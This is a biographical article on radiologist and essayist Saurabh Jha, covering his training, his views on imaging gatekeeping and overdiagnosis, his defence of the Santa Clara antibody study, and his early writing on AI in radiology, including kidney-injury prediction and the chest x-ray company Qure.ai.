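# Saurabh Jha: radiologist, essayist and skeptic of forecasts that AI will replace radiologists

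## From surgery in Britain to a radiology post at Penn

Saurabh Jha is a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania ("Penn") in Philadelphia who specializes in the heart and chest. He also writes essays on medicine, health policy and artificial intelligence (AI). Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as x-rays, CT and MRI scans and report the findings to other doctors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. But the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and the country has a huge shortage of them, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026). Radiology has since become the usual test case in arguments over AI and employment. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some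 radiologists with AI* (2026) calls it "ground zero". People outside medicine who want to know what Hinton got wrong often want to hear from a radiologist who uses the software. The podcast company Pushkin gave Jha an episode on AI and the future of work, and the physician Robert Wachter quotes him on why the current tools do not save time in *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on AI in healthcare.

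### Training and posts

Jha earned degrees in anatomy in 1994 and medicine in 1997 from the University of London, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Saurabh Jha, MBBS MRCS MS*. He attended medical school at Guy's Hospital. In *Britain’s junior doctors are not apprentices*, Jha (2016) recalled his first night on call in a London emergency room, which he and one other junior doctor covered from midnight to 8 am. A year earlier he had been a student skipping lectures. The senior nurse saw his face and told him to look as if he knew what he was doing.

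He then trained in surgery for three years, according to a profile of him by the radiologist Richard Gunderman (2015) in *Education in Professionalism*. His British training posts were at Medway Maritime, St Thomas', King's College and St Bartholomew's hospitals. Afterwards he spent a year in Australia at Maryborough Base Hospital, in what he calls "a remote outpost" in his University of Pennsylvania profile, *Saurabh Jha, MBBS, MRCS, MS*.

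Jha has explained his move out of surgery in two ways. He told the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging that he had wanted to be a particle physicist, but Maxwell's equations scared him off and he chose medicine instead. He started in surgery, then realized that he liked to diagnose problems and let other people fix them. In *Should I go into radiology?*, Jha (2015) describes a bad night on call when a senior colleague asked him whether he loved surgery. Jha said that he liked it. The colleague warned him that a surgeon who does not love the work unconditionally, as one loves a child, will be unhappy. Jha writes that a radiologist only has to like the work. Both stories sound as if he has told them many times, but they are consistent with each other.

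He came to the United States in about 2003, completed a radiology residency and a fellowship at Penn, and became board certified in diagnostic radiology in 2006. He earned a master's degree in health policy research from Penn in 2012 and began a two-year education grant that year. RSNA's *Radiologists are Key in Optimizing Imaging Use* describes the grant as supporting a curriculum for trainees on the economics of imaging and how to value a diagnostic test.

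Penn Medicine's provider page, *Saurabh Jha, MD*, lists him as currently professor of radiology, division chief of cardiovascular imaging and co-director of the cardiothoracic imaging fellowship. Many older pages still list him as an associate professor, including a university profile last updated in February 2026. He also contributes articles and podcasts to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and has led a team that took AI-enabled chest x-rays to Everest Base Camp in Nepal.

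### What a radiologist does, and the two ways to be wrong

A radiologist reads scans that other doctors request and technologists take, then dictates a report. In *Who will be the Third Umpire*, Jha (2024) divides the reading into detection, such as spotting a nodule (a small round shadow) in a lung, and inference, such as deciding whether the nodule is cancer.

Inference often depends on facts that are not in the image. Wachter remembers a chest radiologist in the early years of AIDS who would call a faint smudge on an x-ray normal if the patient was a 50-year-old straight man, and a deadly lung infection if he was a 26-year-old gay man. Radiologists also compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, which may be of another type and months or years old. Jha told Diagnostic Imaging that getting this context was his biggest daily difficulty, because doctors paste so much text into medical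 records that the patient's original complaint is hard to find.

He therefore advises students who want to become radiologists to avoid radiology rotations and spend the time in intensive care, the emergency department and the operating room. He thinks a radiologist with clinical sense and a mediocre eye will do better than one with a sharp eye and no clinical sense. In 2015 he wrote that the second kind merely lists possible diagnoses, which IBM's Watson, an AI system of the time, would eventually do better.

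A radiologist can miss a disease or report one that isn't there. A post on The BMJ's blog site put the error rate in daily practice at around 3–5%, rising to 20–30% for complex studies such as CT and MRI, and estimated that at least a million of the roughly 40 million radiology reports issued in England each year contain a mistake. Most of these mistakes probably do no harm, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

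Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, so low sensitivity means more missed disease. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, so low specificity means more false alarms. A radiologist can usually increase one by accepting less of the other. For example, a radiologist who calls every faint shadow a possible tumor will miss few tumors but frighten many healthy people.

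How much the false alarms matter depends on how many of the people scanned are ill. Suppose a hypothetical test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10 of the 1,000 people tested have the disease. The test detects 9 of those 10 but also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged, or one in twelve, are ill.

Jha thinks American radiology has gone much too far towards sensitivity. "We have made a dog's dinner out of specificity," he told Diagnostic Imaging, and his one piece of advice to the profession was to get better at calling normal scans normal and at telling mild disease from severe. He most dislikes reports that hedge by saying they "can't rule out" pneumonia or cancer. A radiologist who writes this avoids missing a disease but doesn't clear the patient. He is equally impatient with detail for its own sake. When a CT salesman drew gasps from an audience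 by showing a tiny artery in sharp focus, Jha asked how seeing it would change the treatment.

Assistive AI gives findings to a radiologist, who still reads the scan and signs the report. Autonomous AI produces a final reading that no radiologist checks. Most of the argument about jobs depends on this difference, because a hospital that buys assistive AI still needs a radiologist to read scans.

Jha compares today's assistive programs to a backseat driver who keeps pointing out hazards. To help, he told Wachter, the software should take over the driving and let him sit back. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, similarly says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether every finding is real. With the invented test above, that would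 mean 99 false alarms for every 9 true findings. More accurate software will still make some mistakes that a person would not, Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine, which leaves the radiologist searching through many correct answers for the rare wrong one.

Still, assistive AI can save labor in the right arrangement. Wachter describes a trial of roughly 80,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software analyzed each scan first. If it flagged nothing suspicious, one radiologist signed off on the result. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan as usual. Radiologists in the AI group detected 20% more cancers with 44% less reading work, which is evidence against the backseat-driver picture as a general rule. But most of the saving came from dropping the second radiologist, so a hospital that already uses only one per mammogram couldn't save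 work that way.

### The 2013 essay on gatekeepers

Jha's doubts about American imaging go back to his first night on call in the United States. He told Gunderman that a doctor asked for emergency CT scans of the head and chest of a patient who had fainted, to rule out a stroke and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Jha was sure no British hospital would do both scans. He called the doctor and asked for the patient's oxygen level, the result of a blood test for clotting and the Wells score, a checklist for estimating how likely a clot is. She sounded amused and asked how any of that would help him find the clot.

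Her question makes sense if a radiologist's job begins when the scan arrives, but Jha had learned in Britain that it begins earlier. He contrasted British and American practice in "From Imaging Gatekeeper to Service Provider – A Transatlantic Journey", a short essay published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2013. It opens with a British radiologist nicknamed "Dr. No", whose first response to any request for imaging beyond a plain x-ray was to refuse it, according to Sumerdoc's *Radiologist-Service Provider or Gatekeeper* (2013). He was probably not unusual. In *The unreasonable radiologist*, Paul McCoubrie, a consultant in Bristol, remembers a boss with the same nickname who tore up junior doctors' request forms.

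British radiologists could refuse partly because scans were scarce. A US doctor writing on KevinMD (2011) noted that America had twice as many CT scanners per head. Pay was another reason. Jha told Kate Madden Yee, in an interview about the essay titled *Radiologists should be gatekeepers, not service providers*, that radiologists in the National Health Service (NHS) earned a flat salary however many scans they read, and often turned down a scan that would not change the patient's treatment. A surgeon who wanted a CT had to make a good argument for it, and the radiologist had to understand surgery well enough to judge that argument. "Both sides pushed each other," Jha wrote in a passage included in Penn's press release on Newswise, and he believed that this made both better doctors.

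In America Jha found that the radiologist was "Dr. Yes", who agreed to the scans other doctors requested. A radiologist there who declines a scan loses the fee and spends time arguing that could have gone to other paid scans, and the doctor who asked may send the next patient to a more obliging colleague. Jha, who was working nights when Yee interviewed him, said he felt like a drug dealer feeding other doctors' appetite for certainty. He gave her a timetable for an intensive care patient whose x-ray already showed fluid in the lungs: someone suspects a clot at 9:30 pm, the request goes in at 9:32, the patient has the CT at 9:41, and the report at 9:42 shows fluid and no clot. He complained that radiologists had worked hard to shorten those twelve minutes but had not asked why anyone suspected a clot.

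Simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose a gatekeeper turns away low-risk patients, so that 100 of the next 1,000 people scanned are ill instead of 10. The same invented test now finds 90 of them and raises 90 false alarms, so an alarming report is right half the time instead of one time in twelve, even though neither the scanner nor the reader has improved. But anyone ill among the people turned away is diagnosed late or not at all, and Jha's case for the British system rests largely on his own experience, which cannot show how many such patients there were. He does see the appeal of the American attitude. He told Gunderman that because American doctors are slower to decide that nothing can be done, many trauma victims are alive in the United States who would have died in England.

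He proposed a gradual change in which radiologists would first act as consultants, holding joint conferences and going on rounds with the doctors who request scans. Their departments would free up time for this. Radiologists would then begin to refuse scans in low-risk cases. He gave Yee the example of an MRI for a suspected kidney cancer that a CT had already failed to confirm. Jha considered the power to refuse essential, saying that radiologists are not gatekeeping if the other doctor knows he will get the scan in the end.

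Jha knew that some doctors would resent being refused a scan by a colleague who had never seen the patient. He replied in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists as the Medical Imaging Gatekeepers* that they already had to justify their requests to insurance companies. He had less of an answer to the objection that the United States had plenty of scanners. In a passage quoted by Fierce Healthcare's *Radiologists*, he conceded that rationing is easy to defend when something is truly scarce, and that American scanners were not scarce.

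Some radiologists hoped to leave decisions about whether to scan to decision-support software, which advises the ordering doctor on whether a scan is appropriate. Jha found this ironic, telling Health Imaging that the profession worried constantly about becoming a commodity yet might hand "its last bastion of clinical involvement to software." Deciding whether to scan was the part of the job he most wanted to keep from software. The software did not read images, and he made the remark three years before he published anything substantial on AI.

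The essay's forecast has aged badly. Jha urged radiologists to take charge of a coming decline in imaging, and there was some evidence for one at the time. According to figures cited by RSNA, the share of older patients' doctor visits that led to a scan fell from 12.8% in 2003 to 10.6% in 2011, and Medicare's imaging spending per person fell from $418 in 2006 to $390 in 2011. But by 2015 Jha was telling students that demand would not drop suddenly, given an aging population, wider insurance coverage and plenty of lawyers. Britain, meanwhile, has moved some way towards the American habit. In *Scan first, ask questions later?*, written two years into the covid-19 pandemic, the consultant radiologist Giles Maskell reported that demand for scans in the NHS was higher than ever, and that doctors now say "Get a scan and then I'll see the patient".

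## Essays on health policy and the @RogueRad persona

Jha published his gatekeeper essay in a medical journal, but much of his later writing on health policy appeared on The Health Care Blog, a site for arguments about American medicine. He writes there under his Twitter name, @RogueRad, with the motto "I diagnose. You treat."

According to the bylines on his posts, Jha was an associate editor of the blog around the start of 2019 and a contributing editor by the middle of that year. They also list him as host of Radiology Firing Line, a podcast of the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. His guests included an emergency doctor who is also a lawyer, the owners of an MRI business in New Delhi, and the cardiologist Robert Yeh, with whom he discussed a spoof clinical trial of parachutes. In spring 2017 he was a reviewer for Health News Review, which graded news coverage of medical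 research. Between January 2021 and December 2022 he appeared on the blog's video panel, whose host once billed him as a "dangerous radiologist". He later recorded podcasts for AuntMinnie, and he was still writing for the blog in the winter of 2024–25, during a sabbatical in India.

### Satire and authority

In "Godwin's Law and the Rise of Hyperbole on MedTwitter", an essay from 2021 or early 2022, Jha traces his trouble with authority to the age of eight. (Godwin's law is an old internet joke that any online argument will eventually lead to a comparison with Hitler, and MedTwitter is the part of Twitter where doctors argue.) He went to Saturday classes in Hindu culture at a temple in Britain, where the teacher made him stand outside in the cold if he was a minute late. Some of the children called the teacher "Hitler uncle", adding "uncle" out of respect, as they did for anyone their fathers'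 age.

When Jha was old enough to understand what the Nazis had done, he resolved never to use the word "Nazi" lightly. He was surprised by how freely Americans of all political views used it. He calls Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, "loathsome, detestable, a wanker", but says that Goebbels was a mass murderer and needs no adjectives. Jha is happy to be rude, but he objects to people who describe everything bad as the worst thing possible, much as he objects to radiologists who can't tell mild disease from severe.

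His angriest satire is Jha (2022), *British Doctor Suspended for falsely claiming she was “promised” a laptop. WTF!* It concerns the case that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, brought against Manjula Arora, a Manchester GP. Arora had asked her employer for a laptop. The medical director emailed that he had none but would "note your interest when the next rollout happens". She then told the IT department that he had promised her one, and he reported her to the GMC. A tribunal found that she had been dishonest in using one word on one occasion, and Pulse's *GP suspended for ‘dishonesty’ after saying she had been ‘promised’ laptop* confirms that the tribunal suspended her for a month.

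Jha prints the director's email and Arora's words one after the other so that readers can compare them. He says he once confiscated his children's ice cream for accusing him of breaking a promise, and suggests that the director could have done the same. He also makes several jokes about the tribunal consulting the official report on Harold Shipman, a GP who murdered more than two hundred patients. Jha sees some merit in the charge that the GMC is racist, but thinks its deeper fault is that it answers to the public as a whole, so no one in particular can hold it to account. He argues that this lets managers use the threat of a GMC complaint to control doctors whose work they can't fault. He says outrage would change nothing, so doctors should set up their own body to review the GMC's decisions and stop paying their fees if the GMC refuses to cooperate.

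Jha was right about the case but too pessimistic about the outrage. After doctors protested, the General Medical Council (GMC) commissioned an independent review, which found that the dishonesty allegation should never have gone forward. The GMC's *Co-chairs of Dr Arora case review publish findings* includes an apology. Still, nobody could have compelled the GMC to commission the review, which was Jha's original complaint.

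Jha distrusts agreement among scientists about as much as he distrusts managers. In 2017 he welcomed the mixed reaction to a new head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writing, "I fear consensus." The new head had earned money from drug companies. Jha declined to say how much such ties matter, because a real answer would require parallel universes that differed only in those ties. That spring he also made fun of the March for Science, whose marchers were largely defending research budgets, comparing them to Galileo protesting outside the Vatican to ask the Pope for funding.

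Jha is hard to place politically. He teased American conservatives for grieving over Charlie Gard, a British baby with an incurable disease, while they backed health reforms that might harm babies with curable ones. During the pandemic he mocked the libertarian case against vaccine passports, saying that the American state was "too incompetent to either govern adeptly or tyrannize efficiently". He cited the government's paper vaccination card, which anyone could forge. He thought opera houses and other private businesses were more likely than the government to demand proof of vaccination.

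### Overdiagnosis, uncertainty, statistics and insurance

Overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. On his podcast, Jha asked the radiologist Ian Amber about a slightly wide aorta, the body's main artery, measuring 4.1 cm. He asked whether fewer patients would get unnecessary treatment if radiologists called it an "ectasia" instead of an "aneurysm", which sounds like an emergency.

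In "Calcium Scan and Subtractive Medicine" (2017), Jha describes a patient he calls Mrs. Patel. Her cardiologist wanted her to take statins, which lower cholesterol, but she was reluctant. They agreed to decide with a CT scan for calcium in the arteries of her heart. She would take the drug if the scan showed any calcium and refuse it if the score was zero. Jha says agreements like this are the most common reason cardiologists at his hospital order the scan. The plan meets the standard he likes to apply to imaging, since each result leads to a different treatment. But any calcium at all is a very low threshold, and some people who meet it will take a drug for years to treat arteries that would never have troubled them.

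Jha wrote about uncertainty in *Uncertainty and the Diagnostic Leviathan* (2015), an essay in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that librarians index under unnecessary procedures, appendicitis and ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary). He returned to the subject early in the pandemic in "False Negative: Testing's Catch-22". In it, he describes a doctor in a WhatsApp group who had a fever and aching muscles, tested negative for coronavirus, and told the group he was relieved. Others replied with cheerful emojis. Jha then told him to assume he was infected anyway and to quarantine for two weeks with a bottle of scotch.

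Arithmetic can support this counterintuitive advice. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people with such symptoms in an outbreak have the virus, and that the swab detects 70% of infections and never gives a false positive. It misses 24 infected people and correctly clears 20 others, so more than half of those who test negative are infected. Jha pointed out that Li Wenliang, the Chinese ophthalmologist who raised the alarm about the virus and died of it, had tested negative several times. He wrote that before ordering any test, a doctor should ask what a negative result would change.

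In "Why Science is Mistrusted" (2017), Jha criticized a press release from Harvard's school of public health about surgical checklists. The release announced the "first proven" statewide program and a 22% reduction in deaths in South Carolina. Jha objected to "proven" because nobody had randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, and at least one other study had found no benefit. He also disliked the 22% figure, which is a relative reduction. A drop from 100 to 78 deaths per 10,000 operations, for example, would be a 22% reduction but would lower a patient's risk by only 0.22 percentage points.

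Jha can be just as strict about results that interest him. The FIRST trial randomly assigned surgical training programs to strict or flexible limits on working hours. In another essay from 2017, he explained that patients did no worse under the flexible limits, but that the trial couldn't show how many extra hours were safe, or that a surgeon working 100 hours a week was as safe as one working 60.

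He applied the same habit to insurance in "Which Is More Efficient: Employer-Sponsored Insurance or Medicaid?", also from 2017. Medicaid is the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Sally Pipes, who runs a free-market think tank, had argued that employers were more efficient because they spent $3,430 per person while the government spent $9,130. The Princeton economist Uwe Reinhardt replied that people on Medicaid are sicker and need more care. Settling the matter requires measuring how much sicker they are. If they need more than about 2.7 times as much care, Medicaid is cheaper for the same amount of care. Jha regretted that health policy had so few open confrontations of this kind, because students learn from them.

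### The Santa Clara antibody study

Jha's defense of an early covid-19 study depends on specificity, which he thinks American radiologists have neglected. In late November 2024, Donald Trump chose Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford health economist known for opposing lockdowns, to run the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, as McKenzie (2024) reported in *Trump Taps Health Economist to Run NIH*. Jha disagreed with Bhattacharya about the early lockdowns, which Jha thinks saved lives, but in *A Health Economist to lead the NIH* he praised Bhattacharya's courage and said that critics had treated his research unfairly.

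Bhattacharya's team surveyed Santa Clara County, California, on April 3 and 4, 2020. They recruited 3,330 people, mostly through Facebook advertisements, and tested their blood for antibodies, which show a past infection. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for the accuracy of the test and the county's demographics, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had caught the virus. That was 48,000 to 81,000 people, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. If the estimate was right, the virus killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than most experts feared.

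Jha wrote that a leading journal should have published the study. He said the test's specificity was "a whopping 99.5% and could not have been lower than 98.5%."

The first figure matches the team's estimate. At 99.5%, about 17 of 3,330 uninfected people would test positive by mistake, so most of the 50 positives would be real. But at 98.5%, which Jha offers as a reassuring minimum, there would be about 50 mistakes, enough to account for every positive result in the study. The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman made this calculation in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020). He added that the true rate was obviously not zero, but that the data were consistent with zero.

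It was not the team's minimum either. Argyropoulos (2020), in *Is the COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County really 50-85 fold*, quotes the preprint's range of 98.3% to 99.9%. At the lower end, the test would produce about 57 false positives, more than the number of positives in the study. The range was wide because the team had checked the test on only 401 known negative samples, two of which came back positive. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), a reanalysis of these numbers, concludes that the study could not determine how common the infection was. The Health Care Blog had published Argyropoulos's critique four and a half years before it published Jha's defense.

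The survey had the same weakness as the CT scans of low-risk patients that Jha wanted radiologists to refuse, so it is strange that he missed it.

A geneticist and a statistician told The Stanford Daily that the team had also miscalculated its margins of uncertainty, which the geneticist said made them too narrow. The weighting was questionable too. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias*, noted that the team had adjusted for zip code but not for age, and that there were only 50 positive tests for the county's 58 zip codes. People who suspected they had been ill may also have been more likely to volunteer, a bias that adjusting for sex or address would not remove.

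The team revised the paper within about two weeks and published a final version the next year as *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021). By then the team had 14 separate checks of the test's specificity. The estimate was still 99.5%, but the range had narrowed to 99.2% to 99.7%. At 99.2%, about 27 of the 50 positives would be false and about 23 would be real. The team now put the share infected at 1.2% before weighting and 2.8% after, with a range of 1.3% to 4.2% for the weighted figure. The weighted figure implies about 53,000 infections, some 44 times the roughly 1,200 confirmed cases. The unweighted figure implies about 19 times the confirmed cases.

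So the later evidence supports Jha better than the evidence he cites, but it doesn't end the dispute, because the narrower range assumes that the test's specificity was the same in all 14 checks. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) challenges this assumption because the samples came from different populations and the test might perform differently on Santa Clara residents. Gelman's *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) gives a range of 0.7% to 2% if the checks are pooled, and a wider one if specificity varies between checks. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports lower local figures, with antibodies in 0.1% of 1,000 Bay Area blood donors and 0.26% of 387 hospital patients in early April 2020, although neither group was typical of the public.

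Jha is surely right that many more people had caught the virus than the official count showed. But Gelman and Carpenter say everyone knew this at the time, when tests were hard to get. The dispute was over how many more, which the first version of the study could not establish.

His complaint about double standards is stronger. A study of Los Angeles County estimated that 367,000 adults had antibodies, while the county had 8,430 confirmed cases. Jha says nobody demanded an apology for that study, although Gelman had demanded one from the Stanford team. He also says the same critics went quiet when German researchers reported signs of heart inflammation in a surprisingly large share of people who had recovered from covid-19, a result that favored lockdowns. The Los Angeles study supports his complaint less than he suggests, because the Stanford researchers had helped to run it and The Stanford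 Daily quoted the same geneticist urging caution about its early results too.

In *MIT’s science magazine misrepresents critics of Stanford study*, Gelman denied that politics had anything to do with his criticism. He said the Santa Clara paper drew so much criticism because it contained clear errors, had very few positive tests, and got enormous press attention, which led more people to look for mistakes. The last reason partly supports Jha's view, because a paper with the same flaws and a less striking conclusion might have escaped such scrutiny.

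## First writing on AI, 2016 to early 2020

Hinton made his forecast at a 2016 conference, Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff, and said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them, as quoted by the machine learning podcast Data Skeptic. (Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples.) He said it might take ten years instead of five. In 2026, ten years later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

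Others made forecasts like Hinton's. Jha recalls in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Tuberculosis, Part 1* that Ezekiel Emanuel, an architect of Obama's health reform, told radiologists that AI threatened their profession's existence, and that the investor Vinod Khosla expected algorithms to replace 80% of doctors. That winter the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a debate on whether machines would replace its members. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) reported that the answer was either yes, in 20 years, or no, depending on the speaker.

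### The papers with Eric Topol

Jha published his first substantial piece on AI in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, in November 2016. He and his co-author, Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps institute in California, conceded a great deal. *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'* quotes them as writing that radiologists who did not want computers to replace them "must allow themselves to be displaced by computers". They meant that radiologists should pick out the easy parts of their work and hand them over to computers.

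In Diagnostic Imaging's *Q&A* (2016), Jha said that reading a chest x-ray used to be an art because the picture was ambiguous and the radiologist had to be willing to be subjective. CT was clearer but produced far more images and measurements, none of which took much thought. A radiologist reading a badly injured patient's CT now has about 4,000 images to get through. "It's just muscle learning," Jha said, and he thought such work could be automated.

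The paper's first example was screening for lung cancer on CT, since spotting a nodule doesn't require a medical degree. The second was reading the portable chest x-rays that intensive care units use to check that a patient's tubes and lines are in the right place. Jha and Topol called radiologists "overtrained" for this task.

They proposed that radiologists merge with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue and had already automated some of their routine work. AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?* describes how the new doctor, the "information specialist", would work. Software would search the scans and slides, and the specialist would decide which findings mattered for the patient and advise whether another test was worth doing. Training would not take longer, because trainees would spend less time on pattern recognition and physics and more on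 data science and genomics. One specialist supervising the software might handle screening for an entire African town.

Jha had proposed part of this job in 2013, when he wanted American radiologists to advise on scans before anyone ordered them, but the idea attracted little interest. Three years later he presented much the same role as the way for radiologists to survive AI.

Topol was the more excited of the two. He told Diagnostic Imaging that a Harvard group had calculated that computers could read 260 million images a day, all the images in the United States, for $1,000. Asked what patients would gain, Jha said that those with rare diseases would do better, then wondered how likely a healthy person was to be misdiagnosed as ill. He said people could quibble about whether the change would take 40 years or 20, but radiologists had to prepare for it. So he accepted the direction of Hinton's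 forecast but disagreed about the date and about whether anyone should stop training radiologists.

Some radiologists thought he had conceded too much. Sarah Conway had come back from the society's 2016 meeting angry at speakers in black turtlenecks who told young doctors that their jobs would disappear. In *The Radiologisaurus*, Conway (2017) disputed the "overtrained" passage. She wrote that portable x-rays come from some of the sickest patients in the hospital, and that a radiologist who checks a tube also looks at everything else in the picture. Finding a nodule, she argued, is likewise a tiny part of reading a chest CT. She distrusted the older detection software that cluttered her mammograms with circles and triangles, and wrote that a computer had labeled a friend's normal heart tracing as a heart attack.

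Conway's point about everything else in the picture has held up well, though one friend's heart tracing doesn't prove much and she only asserts that no computer could ever replace a radiologist without harming care. Wachter makes a similar point about a patient with unexplained weight loss, whose abdominal CT may show any of hundreds of diseases, while each algorithm looks for one. He also says the AI tools with the most impact in radiology are cancer screening programs, which look for a single disease. That fits Jha and Topol's first example better than their second.

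In February 2018 they published a follow-up in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. According to Ridley's *How can radiologists prepare for future of AI?*, they now wanted radiologists to stop interpreting advanced scans without other information about the patient, and to consider working in intensive care units and emergency departments. They wrote that a report describing only the image is like a map that gives latitude or longitude but not both. To free up time, radiologists should pass portable x-rays to cheaper staff, such as technologists, until AI was ready. This proposal went further than the paper Conway had objected to. They thought the change had to start immediately to produce results in 15 years.

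Jha and Topol's argument is weakest on training. They expected that if AI read head CTs and scans for clots in the lungs, trainees would read fewer of them and would not need to be as good at it as their predecessors. This makes sense if the AI works autonomously, but it could be dangerous if the AI only assists, because the radiologist has to catch its mistakes and will probably catch fewer after reading fewer scans in training. They did propose giving AI "graded responsibility", much as hospitals do with junior doctors, but someone would still need enough skill to judge its work.

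### False alarms about kidneys

By 2019 software was doing some of the integration that Jha and Topol had reserved for information specialists. Reeves, Hassabis and colleagues (2019), a team led by Google's AI company DeepMind, trained a neural network on electronic health records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Such predictions could help because an estimated 11% of hospital deaths follow a failure to notice promptly that a patient is getting worse.

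The records covered 703,782 adults in the US veterans' health system, only about 6% of them women, according to NephJC's *Artificial Intelligence to Overcome Natural Stupidity* (2019), a summary for an online journal club of kidney doctors. The network predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries up to 48 hours ahead, and 84.3% of those that required dialysis within 30 days. It made two false predictions for every correct one.

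Yet *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* reports that the software's AUC was 0.921. AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease, or will get it, than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't account for how rare the disease is. If 20 of 1,000 hospital patients are about to have a kidney injury, software that flags 11 of them and 22 of the other 980 has a specificity of almost 98%, but two-thirds of its alerts are wrong.

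In *The Rise and Rise of Quantitative Cassandras*, Jha (2019) imagined what doctors would do with such alerts. In Greek myth, Cassandra made true prophecies that nobody believed. Jha worried instead about prophecies that are often false but that doctors feel obliged to act on. He cheerfully admitted that he had no idea how one of the team's techniques worked, then predicted "havoc of a scale one struggles to comprehend".

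His examples are invented and rather lurid. In one, a patient taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller is recovering well from surgery. The software predicts kidney injury, which the drug can cause, so his doctors switch him to an opioid. He becomes addicted and dies of an overdose, though his kidneys were never in danger. In another, a patient has very high blood pressure and back pain, and the team suspects a tear in the aorta. An alert makes them afraid to use the contrast dye that a proper CT needs, so they scan without it and miss the tear. An MRI finds it three hours later, but the aorta ruptures. Surgeons save the patient, but the loss of blood destroys his kidneys.

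Patients with less dramatic cases would get daily blood tests and ultrasounds. Jha granted that a warning would help someone who was dehydrated and taking a harmful drug that doctors could stop. But he thought many correct alerts would be overdiagnosis, because doctors define kidney injury mainly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a small rise can be harmless or random.

The network was somewhat better than Jha's account suggests. NephJC reports that 25% of the network's false alerts went to patients who developed a kidney injury later than predicted, and another 24% came after the injury, too late to be of much use. The remaining 51%, about a third of all alerts, went to patients whose kidneys were never injured.

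There is now better evidence on what doctors do when an alert appears. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. The alerts detected rises in creatinine rather than predicting them. The evidence on most outcomes was low quality.

| Outcome, per 1,000 patients | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
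| Deaths | 167 | 161 (no clear difference) |
| Injury became more severe | 190 | 173 |
| Dialysis | 59 | 68 |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | 135 | 196 |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers after the injury | 71 | 53 |

Jha was right that alerts change what doctors do. Doctors took patients off the painkillers, as in his first story, and called in more specialists. They also used more dialysis, which could mean overtreatment or timely treatment. But there was no havoc, as deaths did not rise overall and fewer injuries got worse. The most worrying result is from a 2021 trial, mentioned in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, in which death rates in non-teaching hospitals were higher with alerts. Predictive alerts could do worse than any of these because more of them would go to patients with nothing wrong.

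Jha's distrust of the AUC has held up better than his prediction. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, used hospital records to test how newer networks would perform if they monitored patients continuously. At the same alert setting, the network with the highest AUC, 0.961, flagged nearly everyone, and doctors would have had to check between 18 and 564 patients to find one true case. With a network whose AUC was 0.924, they would have had to check only 1.5 to 2.4. A different setting would have made the first network's results less extreme, but a hospital choosing by AUC would have bought the wrong network.

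### Qure.ai and the perfect score

Jha's most detailed early writing on AI is his report on Qure.ai, a Mumbai company that makes software for reading chest x-rays. He liked the people there and was much more hopeful about their product than about the kidney predictor.

Prashant Warier, a mathematician, and Pooja Rao, a doctor with a doctorate in bioinformatics, founded the company in 2016. Rao had used deep learning to try to predict Alzheimer's disease and found the work frustrating, partly because it is often unclear who has Alzheimer's. She told Jha that AI is useless without the ground truth, the answer treated as correct when an algorithm is trained or tested. She also wanted answers available immediately, which meant studying diseases people already had. Radiology and pathology both met these requirements, but few pathologists had digitized their slides.

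The founders began by asking radiologists what they needed. One wanted software to measure scarring in the lungs, another to measure knee cartilage. Every request was different, and few had much to do with ordinary practice. No one suggested looking for tuberculosis on chest x-rays.

Warier and Rao then realized that they had been talking only to people in places that had radiologists. Jha compares this to the story of Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Second World War who advised engineers to armor bombers where the returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit there had not come back. When people ask Rao whether AI will replace radiologists, she says that most of the world has none to replace. A chest physician who had worked at a hospital in Vellore told Jha that x-rays there sometimes went unread for weeks, including some that showed collapsed lungs or cancer. Warier expected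 AI to reach parts of India before radiologists did, just as mobile phones had arrived before landlines.

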